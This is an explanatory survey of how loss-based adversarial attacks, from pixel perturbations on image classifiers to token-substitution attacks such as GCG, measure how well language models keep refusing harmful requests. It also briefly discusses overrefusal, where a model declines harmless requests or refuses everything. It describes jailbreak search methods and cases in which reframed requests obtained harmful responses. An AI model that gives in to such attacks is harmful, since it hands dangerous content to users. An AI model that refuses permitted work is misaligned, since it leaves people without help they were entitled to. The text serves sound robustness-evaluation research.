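# Measuring refusal robustness of language models with loss-based adversarial attacks

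## Adversarial examples, refusal and what an attack can measure

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to decline some requests. This training works well on plainly worded requests but much less well when someone chooses the wording to get an answer. Researchers attack the models to find out how well the refusals hold. One common method, the loss-based adversarial attack, expresses the attack's goal as a number, called the loss, and uses a computer to search for the input that makes this number as low as possible. Computer-vision researchers developed the method before chatbots, to attack programs that sort images into classes, and most of the vocabulary still comes from that field.

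### One altered image

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning system make a mistake. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) published what became the standard example in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They changed the pixel values of a panda photograph by 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, and the altered picture looks the same as the original to a human eye. GoogLeNet, an image classifier, had labelled the original a panda with 57.7% confidence. It labelled the altered picture a gibbon with 99.3% confidence, according to *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists that reprints the picture.

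The change looks like noise, but Goodfellow and colleagues calculated every part of it. A classifier ends its work with one raw score per class, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities that sum to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The cross-entropy for the correct class $y$ is $-\log p_y$. It is close to zero when the classifier gives that class a high probability, and it grows without limit as the probability falls toward zero. For the panda image, it was about 0.55 before the change. Afterwards, the probability assigned to gibbon left at most 0.7% for panda, so the cross-entropy was at least 4.96. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the image has one entry per pixel value, giving the rate at which the cross-entropy changes as that value increases. The researchers kept only the sign of each entry and moved each pixel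 value by 0.007 in that direction.

They argue that such a small step is enough because the effects of changing each input add up. If a score is a weighted sum of $n$ inputs, with weights of average size $m$, then changing every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction that helps the attack moves the score by $\epsilon m n$. For illustration, with 150,000 pixel values and an average weight size of 0.01, a step of 0.007 moves the score by about 10. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out.

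The 0.007 is a perturbation budget, the largest change that the rules of the test allow. Without a budget the exercise would be pointless, since an attacker could swap the panda for a photograph of a real gibbon. The attack also needs white-box access, which means complete knowledge of the model and its parameters. An attacker with black-box access sends inputs and sees outputs, and cannot compute the gradient directly. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, give a common definition of robustness that has the budget built in:

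$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x' :\, D(x,x') < \epsilon} L(f(x'), y)\right]$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its correct label, $f$ the classifier, $D$ a distance between images and $L$ a measure of error. The average over images is easy to estimate from a few hundred samples, but the maximum is hard because nobody can check every $x'$ within the budget. Evaluators instead use the worst $x'$ that an attack finds, so the accuracy of the measurement depends on how close the attack gets to the true maximum.

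The evaluator cares about whether the model gives a wrong label, but this either happens or doesn't, so it offers no useful gradient. The attacker therefore maximises the cross-entropy instead. A number that an attacker optimises in place of the event of interest is called a surrogate loss. Attackers who prefer to minimise reverse its sign. The cross-entropy can rise without the label changing. For example, an attack that lowers the panda's probability from 57.7% to 51% raises the cross-entropy, but the model still labels the image a panda.

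### From tokens to a response

A language model performs a similar classification repeatedly. Phuong and Hutter (2022) write out the steps in *Formal Algorithms for Transformers*. Software first splits the text into tokens, mostly word fragments, from a fixed vocabulary. A lookup table replaces each token with its embedding, a list of numbers that the model learned in training. The network's layers then update each list to reflect the tokens before it. To predict the next token, the model needs only the last list in the sequence (*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics*, 2025). It converts that list into one logit for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

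A program then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. It may draw the token at random according to the probabilities, as chatbots usually do, or always take the most likely one, which is greedy decoding. Either way the probability of a whole response is a product, which Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, write for a prompt $x$ and a response $y_1, \dots, y_T$ as

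$$p(y_1, \dots, y_T \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

If a model gives the three tokens of some opening the probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the opening as a whole has probability 0.36.

A language model classifies at each step, with tokens as the classes, and developers train it on the same cross-entropy loss as an image classifier. But it has no logit for "refuses" the way an image classifier has one for "panda". The probability of a refusal is the sum of the probabilities of every response that counts as one. That sum is infeasible to compute, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $4 \times 10^{37}$ responses of just eight tokens. A loss-based attack on refusal therefore has to optimise a simpler quantity.

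### Refusal and refusal robustness

A refusal is a response that declines a request the model's developer wants declined. The definition refers to the developer's wishes because people disagree about what is harmful. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a critique of safety evaluations, accept that harm has no universal definition and recommend that tests use only content that most, if not all, developers would consider harmful. Refusal is narrower than safety and easier to test. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, note that most studies of this kind treat the two as the same, and that other researchers increasingly question this.

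Refusal robustness is how reliably a model keeps refusing when someone chooses the wording of the input to make it comply. To measure it, researchers collect requests that the model should refuse and run an attack on the model for each one. A judge, which can be a person or a model, then classifies the responses as harmful or as refusals. The attack success rate is the share of requests for which the attack obtains a response that the judge classifies as harmful.

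A model's refusal rate on plainly worded requests is a poor guide to its robustness. Kapoor and colleagues tested four small open models from 2024 on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. With plain wording and greedy decoding, the attack success rate was 0% for all four. The researchers then tried 18 ready-made ways of reframing a request. For three of the models, at least one reframing obtained a harmful response to every request they tested. For Llama-3.1-8B, the most resistant model, the figure was 76.7%. Wording does not explain the whole gap, because they sampled 100 responses to each reframed request but took only one greedy response to each plain one. Still, the plain test did not reveal that all four models were vulnerable, or that Llama-3.1-8B was more resistant than the others.

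A model can also refuse too much, which is called overrefusal. XSTest tests for this with harmless requests that sound alarming, such as "How do I stab a balloon to make it pop?" In *Position*, a paper on the lack of progress in the field, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe that a defence can make a model safe but useless by refusing everything, so an attack success rate of zero is not an achievement on its own. Beyer and colleagues want evaluators to report overrefusal alongside robustness, much as the 2019 guide asks for a classifier's accuracy on unaltered images. The two figures should stay separate, because a model that declines the balloon question may or may not resist an attack.

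Refusal robustness also lacks an agreed perturbation budget. Rando and colleagues attribute this to the fact that a harmful response should not occur whatever the input, whereas whether the label "gibbon" is a mistake depends on the picture. Researchers therefore generally let the attacker write anything. Some successes are then trivial, such as when the attacker supplies a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it. Evaluators want to know how difficult it is to make the model comply, but Beyer and colleagues report that the field has no agreed definition of difficulty. In practice, researchers rank models by how often a set of known attacks succeeds or by how long the attacks take.

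### Why evaluators look for the worst case

The guide by Carlini and colleagues gives three reasons to test a model on adversarial inputs, even though most users never try to trick a model and their inputs look nothing like these. The first is that some people will attack a system whenever they gain from its misbehaviour. The second applies even without attackers. Suppose one system fails on one input in a billion and another never fails. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the difference. A search aimed at the failure can reveal it, and if a powerful adversary tries to cause a failure and cannot, that is strong evidence that chance will not cause one either. The third is that robustness measures progress towards human abilities, because changes that wreck a classifier's accuracy barely affect people. This argument seems weaker for refusal, since people also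 give in to clever wording.

Researchers rarely search exhaustively for a language model's worst case. Beyer and colleagues say that most work, including their own, looks for attacks that are usable in practice and can be found in a reasonable time. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) similarly distinguishes what is possible for an attacker from what is feasible. With no limit on the input, nearly every model might fail in the strict worst case, which would leave no differences to compare.

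### What a failed attack shows

Attacks measure robustness from one side only. If an attack obtains a harmful response, then an input exists on which refusal fails, and no later experiment can undo that. If it obtains none, the evaluator has learned that this search, with this loss and this amount of computing, found nothing. Let $R$ be the share of test requests on which no permitted input would make the model comply, and $a$ the attack success rate. Then

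$$R \le 1 - a$$

An attack that succeeds on 30% of requests shows that true robustness is at most 70%. If a second attack succeeds on a different 20%, that upper bound drops to 50%, and further attacks can only lower it or leave it unchanged. For this reason, the 2019 guide recommends combining attacks example by example and counting an example as broken if any attack broke it.

Early work on image classifiers shows how misleading an upper bound on robustness can be. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits on adversarial examples, and its error rate under their one-step attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. The resulting accuracy of about 82% is only an upper bound on the classifier's robustness, and a stronger attack might lower it considerably. Carlini and colleagues point out that the one-step attack was never meant as a strong test, and that a weak version of such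 training can defeat it through gradient masking, where gradients give an attack no useful direction although adversarial inputs exist.

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, tried the text attacks then available on Vicuna, an open chatbot of that year, and obtained toxic output in at most 8% of cases. To find out whether Vicuna was robust or the attacks were weak, they built test cases with a guaranteed solution. They used brute force to find inputs that made GPT-2, an older and smaller model, produce a particular rare output, then ran the attacks to see whether they could find any input with the same effect. The better attack failed in nearly 90% of these cases, and in about 69% when it had ten times as many tokens to work with. The team also attacked models that accept images as well as text, and succeeded every time by altering the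 image. They conjectured that a better text attack might do the same to models without image input.

Later results support the conjecture. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG, a token-search attack from later in 2023, against Llama 2, a chat model of the same year. They measured an attack success rate of 91%, counting a request as broken if any prompt tried during the attack worked. When they ran the attack with a small bug, which failed to allow for the invisible white-space token at the start of Llama 2's responses, the rate was 63%. An evaluator with that bug would have concluded that the model resisted 37% of requests, when the true figure was at most 9%. *Risk Under Pressure* also cites 2025 work by Nasr and colleagues, in which many defences that looked robust in non-adaptive tests failed badly under stronger attacks adapted to them.

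A recorded success is only as reliable as the method used to judge it. The 2023 experiments on Vicuna used a simple check for toxic words, which counted a few responses as successes even though the model immediately retracted the rude phrase it had produced.

Attacks measure an upper bound on refusal robustness. A lower bound would need a proof that no permitted input succeeds as an attack. Such proofs exist for image classifiers, but the 2019 guide notes that they cover only specific test images and that verifying even modestly sized networks is often computationally infeasible. No such proof exists for language models, and Rando and colleagues see little hope of equally principled defences there, where neither the harm nor the set of permitted inputs has a formal definition.

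Anyone who takes a failed loss-based attack as a sign of robust refusal therefore has two questions to answer. The first is whether the experience with image classifiers carries over to language models. The choice of loss alone has changed the measured robustness of image classifiers by many percentage points, and Carlini and colleagues left open in 2023 whether such lessons would transfer. The second is whether the usual loss measures refusal. This loss is the negative log-probability of a target continuation, which is a fixed opening of a compliant answer. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that a precise definition may not be a sensible one. For example, defining unsafe behaviour as any response that contains the word "hibiscus" would be exact but worthless. The opening of a compliant answer is much more relevant to failed refusal, but a model can produce the opening and then decline.

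## How the choice of loss changes measured robustness in image classifiers

An attack on an image classifier combines a loss, which expresses the attacker's goal as a number, with a search for an image that improves that number. Either part can fail on its own. Researchers who test classifiers mostly use the same search, so they can change the loss and see how much the measured robustness changes.

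### Projected gradient descent

The one-step attack on the panda photograph changed every pixel value once, by the full perturbation budget. The gradient behind that step describes the classifier only near the original image, so a large step may overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and computes a new gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the case for it as the standard attack. If the budget lets each pixel value change by at most $\epsilon$, the attack runs like this:

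1. Start from a random image within the budget of the original.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the current image.
3. Move every pixel value by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Move any pixel value that is now over budget back to the nearest permitted value. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, then try again from other random starting points. The attack succeeds if the classifier mislabels any of the resulting images.

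With $S$ for the set of permitted changes and $\Pi$ for the projection, one step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

If a pixel has a value of 100 and the budget is 8, the attack can change it to any value from 92 to 108. If the attack starts at 103 and moves in steps of 2, and the gradient stays positive, the value goes to 105, 107 and then 109, which the projection brings back to 108.

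PGD treats pixel values as continuous, although image files store them as whole numbers from 0 to 255. This makes little difference for images. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, solved the continuous problem and rounded the result, which weakened their attacks slightly. When they needed to restore an attack's strength, they searched the neighbouring whole numbers by changing one pixel value at a time, and this never failed.

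Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, using cross-entropy as the loss. The runs ended at different images but at very similar loss values, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find much higher loss values, and called PGD a "universal" adversary of that kind. Their own classifiers have held up fairly well against later attacks. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a much stronger set of attacks lowered one classifier's robust accuracy from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly under attack. But the 100,000 restarts all used the same loss, so they show only that the search maximises that loss consistently, not whether another loss would have fooled the classifier more often.

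### Replacing the label with a number

The search needs a surrogate loss because a label changes in jumps and so offers no useful gradient. Carlini and Wagner wanted the smallest change $\delta$ that makes a classifier assign a chosen wrong class $t$. They replaced the condition on the label with a function $f$ that is zero or negative exactly when the classifier assigns $t$, and then minimised

$$\|\delta\|_p + c \cdot f(x+\delta)$$

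The first term measures the size of the change, and the constant $c$ sets the weight on fooling the classifier. Many functions meet the condition on $f$, and Carlini and Wagner tried seven of them on 1,000 random instances from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The table shows their results for a randomly chosen target class and for the hardest target class. These results use the same method of keeping pixel values valid as their final attack. Distortion is the average size of the change, so a lower value means a better attack.

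| Objective | Random target: success | Distortion | Hardest target: success | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 100% | 4.35 | 100% | 7.76 |
| Gap between probabilities | 44% | 3.22 | 18% | 2.93 |
| Smoothed gap between probabilities | 44% | 3.47 | 17% | 3.09 |
| Shortfall of the target's probability below 0.5 | 55% | 4.03 | 24% | 3.55 |
| Logarithm of the target's probability | 100% | 3.58 | 100% | 6.42 |
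| Gap between logits | 100% | 3.47 | 100% | 6.03 |
| Smoothed gap between logits | 100% | 3.53 | 100% | 6.20 |

In Carlini and Wagner's comparison of attack objectives, cross-entropy succeeded every time, while three others failed on about half of the random targets and on most of the hardest ones. These results don't quite support their claim that cross-entropy performed worst. The low average distortions of the other three are misleading because they cover only successful attacks, which leaves out the difficult images. Cross-entropy was the worst of the four objectives that always succeeded, with changes about a quarter larger than those from the objective based on the gap between logits. The formula for the fifth objective is misprinted and takes the logarithm of a number that is never positive, so it is hard to know exactly what they ran for that objective.

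They attribute the differences to the size of the gradient. A probability close to zero barely responds to small changes in the image, so an objective built on it needs a huge $c$ to get the search moving. Once the image has changed a little, the gradient grows exponentially. The same $c$ is then far too large, and the amount of distortion has almost no influence on the search. For the objective based on a shortfall below 0.5, they needed an average constant of $10^6$.

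Defensive distillation is a training method that had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. But when Carlini and Wagner attacked distilled classifiers using the gap between logits as the loss, they succeeded on every image.

### Why confidence makes the cross-entropy gradient vanish

Most evaluators use a simpler set-up than Carlini and Wagner's. They fix the budget, accept any wrong label, and maximise the cross-entropy for the correct class $y$. Written in logits, this is

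$$\mathrm{CE}(x,y) = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

and its gradient with respect to the image is

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y - 1)\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \nabla_x z_i = \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \left(\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y\right)$$

The second form follows because the probabilities sum to 1. Each bracket is a useful direction because it raises the logit of a wrong class $i$ relative to the correct one. But the formula multiplies each bracket by $p_i$, the probability of that wrong class. If the classifier is confident and correct, every $p_i$ is close to zero, so the gradient is also close to zero.

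With two classes, only one bracket remains. Its factor is $1/(1+e^{g})$, where $g$ is the gap between the correct logit and the wrong one. A gap of 2 gives a factor of 0.119. Multiplying all the classifier's logits by 10 doesn't change which is larger, so every image keeps its label and the classifier is exactly as robust as before. But the gap is now 20, and the factor is about $2 \times 10^{-9}$. The bracket is ten times larger, so the gradient as a whole shrinks by a factor of nearly six million.

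In exact arithmetic, tiny gradients would not affect PGD, because it uses only the gradient's sign. But computers round, and Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, point out that the usual single-precision format cannot represent numbers much smaller than $10^{-38}$. A gradient entry smaller than that becomes zero, so its sign is also zero and PGD does not change the pixel. Rounding can cause errors well before gradients get this small. At a gap of 20, $p_y$ is so close to 1 that single precision stores it as 1, and a program that computes $p_y - 1$ directly loses the first term of the gradient.

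Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined a defence whose largest logit was typically near 0 and whose others were near −200, which makes the factor about $10^{-87}$. In tests by Croce and Hein, a classifier with this defence kept an accuracy of 85.6% under attacks on the cross-entropy, but its accuracy fell below 1% under attacks on either of two losses based on logits.

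Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, found this problem in ordinary networks too, where large weights alone can inflate the gaps between logits. Many of the images on which an attack failed had a cross-entropy below $10^{-8}$. The most effective remedy was to aim at the second most likely class instead of away from the correct one. For one small network trained on CIFAR-10, this lowered accuracy under PGD from 6.26% to 0.10% with the same number of attempts, and accuracy under a one-step attack from 28.66% to 9.93%. The remedy had a smaller effect on another network when they trained it with a penalty on large weights, as expected if large weights contribute to the problem.

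Targeting a class keeps the cross-entropy gradient from becoming small when the classifier is confident in the correct class $y$. The cross-entropy for a target class $t$ is $-\log p_t$, and its gradient is $\sum_{i \neq t} p_i (\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_t)$. When the classifier is confident in $y$, the factor $p_y$ is close to 1, so the gradient is not scaled down. It fades only once the target class has become likely, and by then the attack has succeeded. All the attacks in Carlini and Wagner's table were targeted, so small gradients explain the poor results of some other losses better than they explain those of cross-entropy. The usual loss for attacks on language models is also a cross-entropy toward a chosen target, so this failure should matter less there.

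### Two losses built on logits

A more direct remedy is to leave out the probabilities. The margin loss, which researchers often call the CW loss after Carlini and Wagner, is

$$\mathrm{CW}(x,y) = -z_y + \max_{i \neq y} z_i$$

This loss is positive exactly when some wrong class has a higher logit than the correct one, meaning the predicted label is wrong. Its gradient is one of the bracketed terms in the previous formula, without the probability factor. Carlini and Wagner's original version uses a target class and can require its logit to exceed all others by a chosen amount, which also affects whether the image fools other classifiers.

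Multiplying all the logits by 10 multiplies the margin loss by 10 as well. This makes no difference to the sign of its gradient, but Croce and Hein note that an extreme rescaling could still cause trouble in principle. They wanted a loss that depends on nothing except what determines the classifier's decisions, and proposed the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR):

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = \frac{\max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

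Here $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits, so the loss needs at least three classes. Suppose that a classifier gives the correct class a logit of 5 and two wrong classes 3 and 1. The three losses respond to changes in the logits as follows:

| Logits | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1 | 0.143 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Add 7 to each: 12, 10, 8 | 0.143 | −2 | −0.5 |
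| Multiply each by 10: 50, 30, 10 | 0.000000002 | −20 | −0.5 |

Adding a constant to every logit changes none of the three losses. Multiplying every logit by the same positive factor scales the margin loss by that factor, and only the DLR stays the same. For a correctly labelled image, the DLR lies between −1 and 0. Its denominator also pushes the search toward images where the two leading classes are close and the third is well behind, so the predicted label is about to change.

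### How much the figures move

Croce and Hein compared the three losses on 43 classifiers, nearly all from published work on defences. They kept the budget and the number of steps the same and used a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. Average robust accuracy was 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the margin loss and 48.53% with the DLR loss.

Two classifiers account for nearly two thirds of the gap between the first two averages. Accuracy under cross-entropy and the margin loss differed by about 85 points for the defence with logits near −200 and by 39 points for another classifier. For most of the classifiers, the difference was a few points at most. The second classifier kept 78.9% accuracy under cross-entropy whatever step size the researchers chose, and about 40% under the margin loss. When they divided its logits by a constant before attacking with cross-entropy, the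 attack worked much better, which is good evidence that the scale of the logits had been protecting the classifier.

No single loss gives the strongest attack on every classifier. A third classifier's accuracy was 67.8% under cross-entropy, 63.8% under the margin loss and 36.6% under the DLR loss. But for the CIFAR-10 classifier by Mądry and colleagues, cross-entropy gave the lowest accuracy, at 44.6%, compared with 45.6% under the margin loss and 46.0% under the DLR loss. Cross-entropy was also the most effective loss against classifiers with a random component, perhaps because it keeps lowering the classifier's confidence in the correct class, so the wrong label persists when the randomness changes.

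An attack's implementation can exaggerate the difference between losses. In one evaluation that Tramèr and colleagues examined, attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy and over 32% of the time with the margin loss. They normally expect a difference of a few points or less, so they read the code and found that its version of PGD did not take the sign of the gradient. Each step was therefore proportional to the gradient, whose size under cross-entropy can range from $10^{-5}$ or less when the classifier is confident to about 1 when it is undecided. The gradient of the margin loss tends to vary by no more than a factor of ten.

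Since the best loss depends on the classifier, Croce and Hein combined several attacks into a standard test called AutoAttack. It runs their version of PGD twice, once with cross-entropy and once with a form of the DLR loss that targets one wrong class at a time. It also runs FAB, which searches for the smallest change that alters the label, and Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients. An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 classifiers without a random component and compared the results with the accuracies that the developers had reported. AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy for all but one classifier, where the result was within 0.03 points of the reported accuracy. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 classifiers, and more than 30 points for eight of those.

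Not all of this comes from the loss, since AutoAttack also changes the search and takes the worst result of four attacks. Comparing the component attacks roughly separates the effect of the loss from these other changes. The DLR attack was never more than 12 points behind the best attack on any classifier, while the cross-entropy attack was as much as 89 points behind.

### Gradient masking

A vanishing cross-entropy gradient is one case of gradient masking, and changing the loss fixes it. In other cases no choice of loss helps, because the classifier itself has no useful gradient. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018, whose developers had claimed but not proved resistance to white-box attacks. Seven relied on gradient masking, and the researchers got past six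 of these completely and one partly, without exceeding the developers' budgets.

They describe three ways in which a defence produces the effect, each with its own remedy:

- A defence may include an operation with no meaningful gradient, such as one that rounds its input. The attacker runs the real operation forwards and substitutes a smooth approximation when computing the gradient.
- It may add randomness, so that one gradient reflects one random draw. The attacker averages the gradient over many draws.
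- It may process the input through a long loop, which makes the gradient vanish or explode. The attacker rewrites the problem in other variables so that the gradient need not pass through the loop.

The two remaining defences trained the classifier on adversarial examples. One was the method of Mądry and colleagues. Athalye and colleagues found no sign of masking in that method and measured an accuracy of 47%, which did not contradict the original claims.

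A later defence, k-winners-take-all, was designed to have no useful gradient. It sets all but the largest values in each layer to zero, so tiny changes to the image make the logits jump. Croce and Hein measured about 32% accuracy on one such classifier with each of their three losses, but all three overestimated its robustness. Square Attack, which needs no gradient, reduced the accuracy to 20.4%, and to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images when they gave it more attempts. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a different network with the same defence, averaging the gradient over thousands of nearby images at each step. Their attack reduced accuracy to 0.16%, from the 50.0% that the defence's developers had reported.

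Athalye and colleagues listed five signs of masking that an evaluator can check for:

- One-step attacks do better than attacks with many steps.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks.
- Some attacks fail even with an unlimited budget.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that a gradient-based attack misses.
- A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.

Any of these five signs is a reason for suspicion, but their absence proves little. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) studied a defence that adds random noise to a network's weights and shows none of the signs. On a subset of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, one form of the noise raised accuracy under PGD from 50.9% to 60.6%. When they averaged the gradient over 25 draws of the noise, accuracy fell to 44.5%, lower than without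 the defence.

### Consistent losses

In the cases so far, the search failed to find the best value of the loss. Tramèr and colleagues say that many evaluations have a deeper problem, because the best value of the loss isn't a successful attack. They call a loss consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack (or a lower value, if the attacker minimises the loss). A loss is not consistent if an optimiser that always finds its best value can still miss a successful input when one exists. More steps, more restarts and better gradients will not fix an inconsistent loss.

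The clearest example from Tramèr and colleagues is a defence with one detector per class. Each detector scores the image, the highest score decides the label, and the system rejects the image if that score is low. The developers' own attack maximised the highest score among the wrong classes. Suppose the correct class scores 5 and the others score 2 and 1. An attack that adds 4 to every score raises this loss from 2 to 6, but the label stays correct. Tramèr and colleagues instead used a loss that first makes a chosen wrong class score highest and then raises that class's score further. They ran the attack for each wrong class in turn, and the system's robust accuracy fell from 55% to 37%.

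By this definition, cross-entropy for the correct class is also inconsistent when there are more than two classes. Suppose one altered image gives the correct class a probability of 0.40 and two wrong classes 0.30 each. Its cross-entropy is 0.92, but the classifier still labels the image correctly. Another gives the correct class 0.45 and one wrong class 0.55. Its cross-entropy is lower, at 0.80, but the classifier labels it incorrectly. An attack that maximises cross-entropy would select the first image. The margin loss ranks them correctly because it is positive only for the second.

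*Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) makes this argument against cross-entropy and measures how much it matters. On CIFAR-10, PGD succeeded on 48.27% of images with cross-entropy, 49.13% with the margin loss, and 51.36% when it attacked each wrong class separately using the plain difference between two logits. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the rates were 41.89%, 45.08% and 47.56%. Some of the last gain may come from making one attempt per class. These differences are small beside the collapses caused by vanishing gradients, so the inconsistency of cross-entropy seems to be a minor flaw for ordinary classifiers. Gao and colleagues also found that plain logits did better than six ways of rescaling them, including the DLR's, but the classifier they tested was trained on adversarial examples and may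 not have had the extreme logits that the DLR guards against.

An inconsistent loss can still produce a good attack. One defence that Tramèr and colleagues tested takes a majority vote among three networks. They attacked it by maximising the cross-entropy of the networks' average probabilities. They knew this loss was inconsistent, because an attack has to fool only two networks to change the vote, and effort on the third is wasted. The attack still reduced the defence's accuracy to 1.5%, where the original evaluation had reported 13.5% with a larger budget. The lower figure is valid despite the inconsistent loss, because the evaluator checks the label of each altered image. An inconsistent loss is a problem only when the attack fails. If this attack had left the accuracy at 60%, the evaluator could not have known whether the defence or the loss was responsible.

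### Current practice

Vision researchers now generally combine a standard test, usually AutoAttack, with attacks designed for the particular defence. Gao and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the field regarded AutoAttack as the most reliable method, but they found that it needed 65 to 100 times as much computation as a common 20-step version of PGD. Their own attack gave comparable results in about 3% of AutoAttack's time. Croce and Hein, who developed AutoAttack, present it as a minimum test for any new defence.

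Adaptive attacks are harder to standardise. The evaluator builds each one, including its loss, for a specific defence. Tramèr and colleagues report that almost no papers on defences included an adaptive attack in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. They then took thirteen recent defences, most of which had already been tested with adaptive attacks, and found stronger attacks on every one using only known techniques. The developers had often reused an adaptive attack from earlier work without changing its loss to suit the new defence. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that designing adaptive attacks cannot be automated, since no single attack would have been enough for all thirteen defences.

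When the best attack still leaves a defence with some accuracy, the evaluator has to argue that a stronger attack would not lower it much further. Tramèr and colleagues made this argument for the system of detectors, whose accuracy they could not reduce below 37%. The defence was simple and showed no sign of masking, and their loss used none of the budget on irrelevant goals. Doubling the number of steps and using ten random starts lowered accuracy by only one more point. They considered a much lower figure unlikely, but acknowledged that without a proof any such estimate is empirical.

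## What changes when the input is text

When an attack on an image classifier fails, the loss is often the cause. The search is usually less of a problem because pixel values can change in tiny steps, which lets the attack follow the gradient. A prompt consists of discrete tokens, so it cannot be changed in tiny steps. This makes the search much harder, and an attack on a language model can fail even if its loss measures exactly what the attacker wants.

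### Rounding pixels and rounding words

Rounding an adversarial image to whole pixel values barely weakens it, because each value moves by at most half a unit, while a common budget allows changes of 8 units.

A language model also works with continuous numbers, because it first replaces each token with an embedding. An attacker with white-box access can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the embeddings and follow it, as projected gradient descent does with pixels. But the search will usually end at embeddings that belong to no token. To get text, the attacker must replace each one with the embedding of a real token, and the nearest may be far away. If an embedding had 4,000 numbers and each could take only two values, there would be about $10^{1204}$ possible embeddings, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would cover $10^5$ of them. Moving to the nearest token can undo all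 the search's progress. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), which tests defences with adaptive attacks, calls gradient-based attacks on text brittle for this reason.

An attacker can avoid the rounding by searching through tokens directly, but there are too many combinations to try them all. *May I have your Attention?* (Pandya, Labunets and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 25 free positions and a vocabulary of 100,000, which allow $10^{125}$ sequences. Even changing a single token in a given sequence allows 2.5 million alternatives, and the attacker has to run the model on each one to find its loss.

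### No agreed meaning of "small"

The budget for an image ensures that its correct label stays the same. A picture of a panda still clearly shows a panda after each pixel value has changed by 0.007. Rando and colleagues describe resistance to such changes as necessary but not sufficient for robustness, and say it makes different defences comparable.

The number of tokens changed in a text doesn't measure how much its meaning has changed. Inserting "not" adds one token and can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while a paraphrase can replace every token and preserve the meaning. Beyer and colleagues note that researchers use the word "robustness" in two ways. Some mean that the output stays stable under limited changes to the input, and others mean that the model keeps following its developer's wishes.

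Most researchers who run token-level attacks leave the request unchanged and let the attack add a fixed number of tokens. This makes the search manageable, but real attackers face no such limit, and Pandya and colleagues point out that many models accept tens of thousands of tokens. The number of added tokens is also a poor measure of how hard an attack is. In their 2023 experiments, Carlini and colleagues let an attack called ARCA change up to 30 tokens. Against a version of LLaMA trained to chat but not to avoid harmful output, ARCA succeeded 2% of the time when these tokens came before the user's question and 61% of the time when they came after it.

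### Gradients that suggest substitutions

Attackers use gradients on text in two main ways. In the more successful one, they keep real tokens throughout and use the gradient only as a guide to which ones to replace.

This requires a gradient with respect to a token, but a token is an entry in a list, and looking up its embedding provides no gradient. *ADAPT* (2026), a paper on interpreting language models, explains the usual solution. The token is represented as a one-hot vector, with a 1 for the token in use and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. Multiplying this vector by the table of embeddings gives the same result as the look-up and has a gradient with respect to the vector.

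Let $e_u$ be the embedding of the current token $u$, and $\nabla L$ the gradient of the loss with respect to that embedding. The estimated effect of replacing $u$ with another token $v$ is

$$L(e_v) - L(e_u) \approx \nabla L \cdot (e_v - e_u)$$

The entry for $v$ in the one-hot gradient is $\nabla L \cdot e_v$. Since $\nabla L \cdot e_u$ is the same for every $v$, these entries rank all possible replacements by their estimated effect. A single gradient computation therefore ranks the whole vocabulary at every position.

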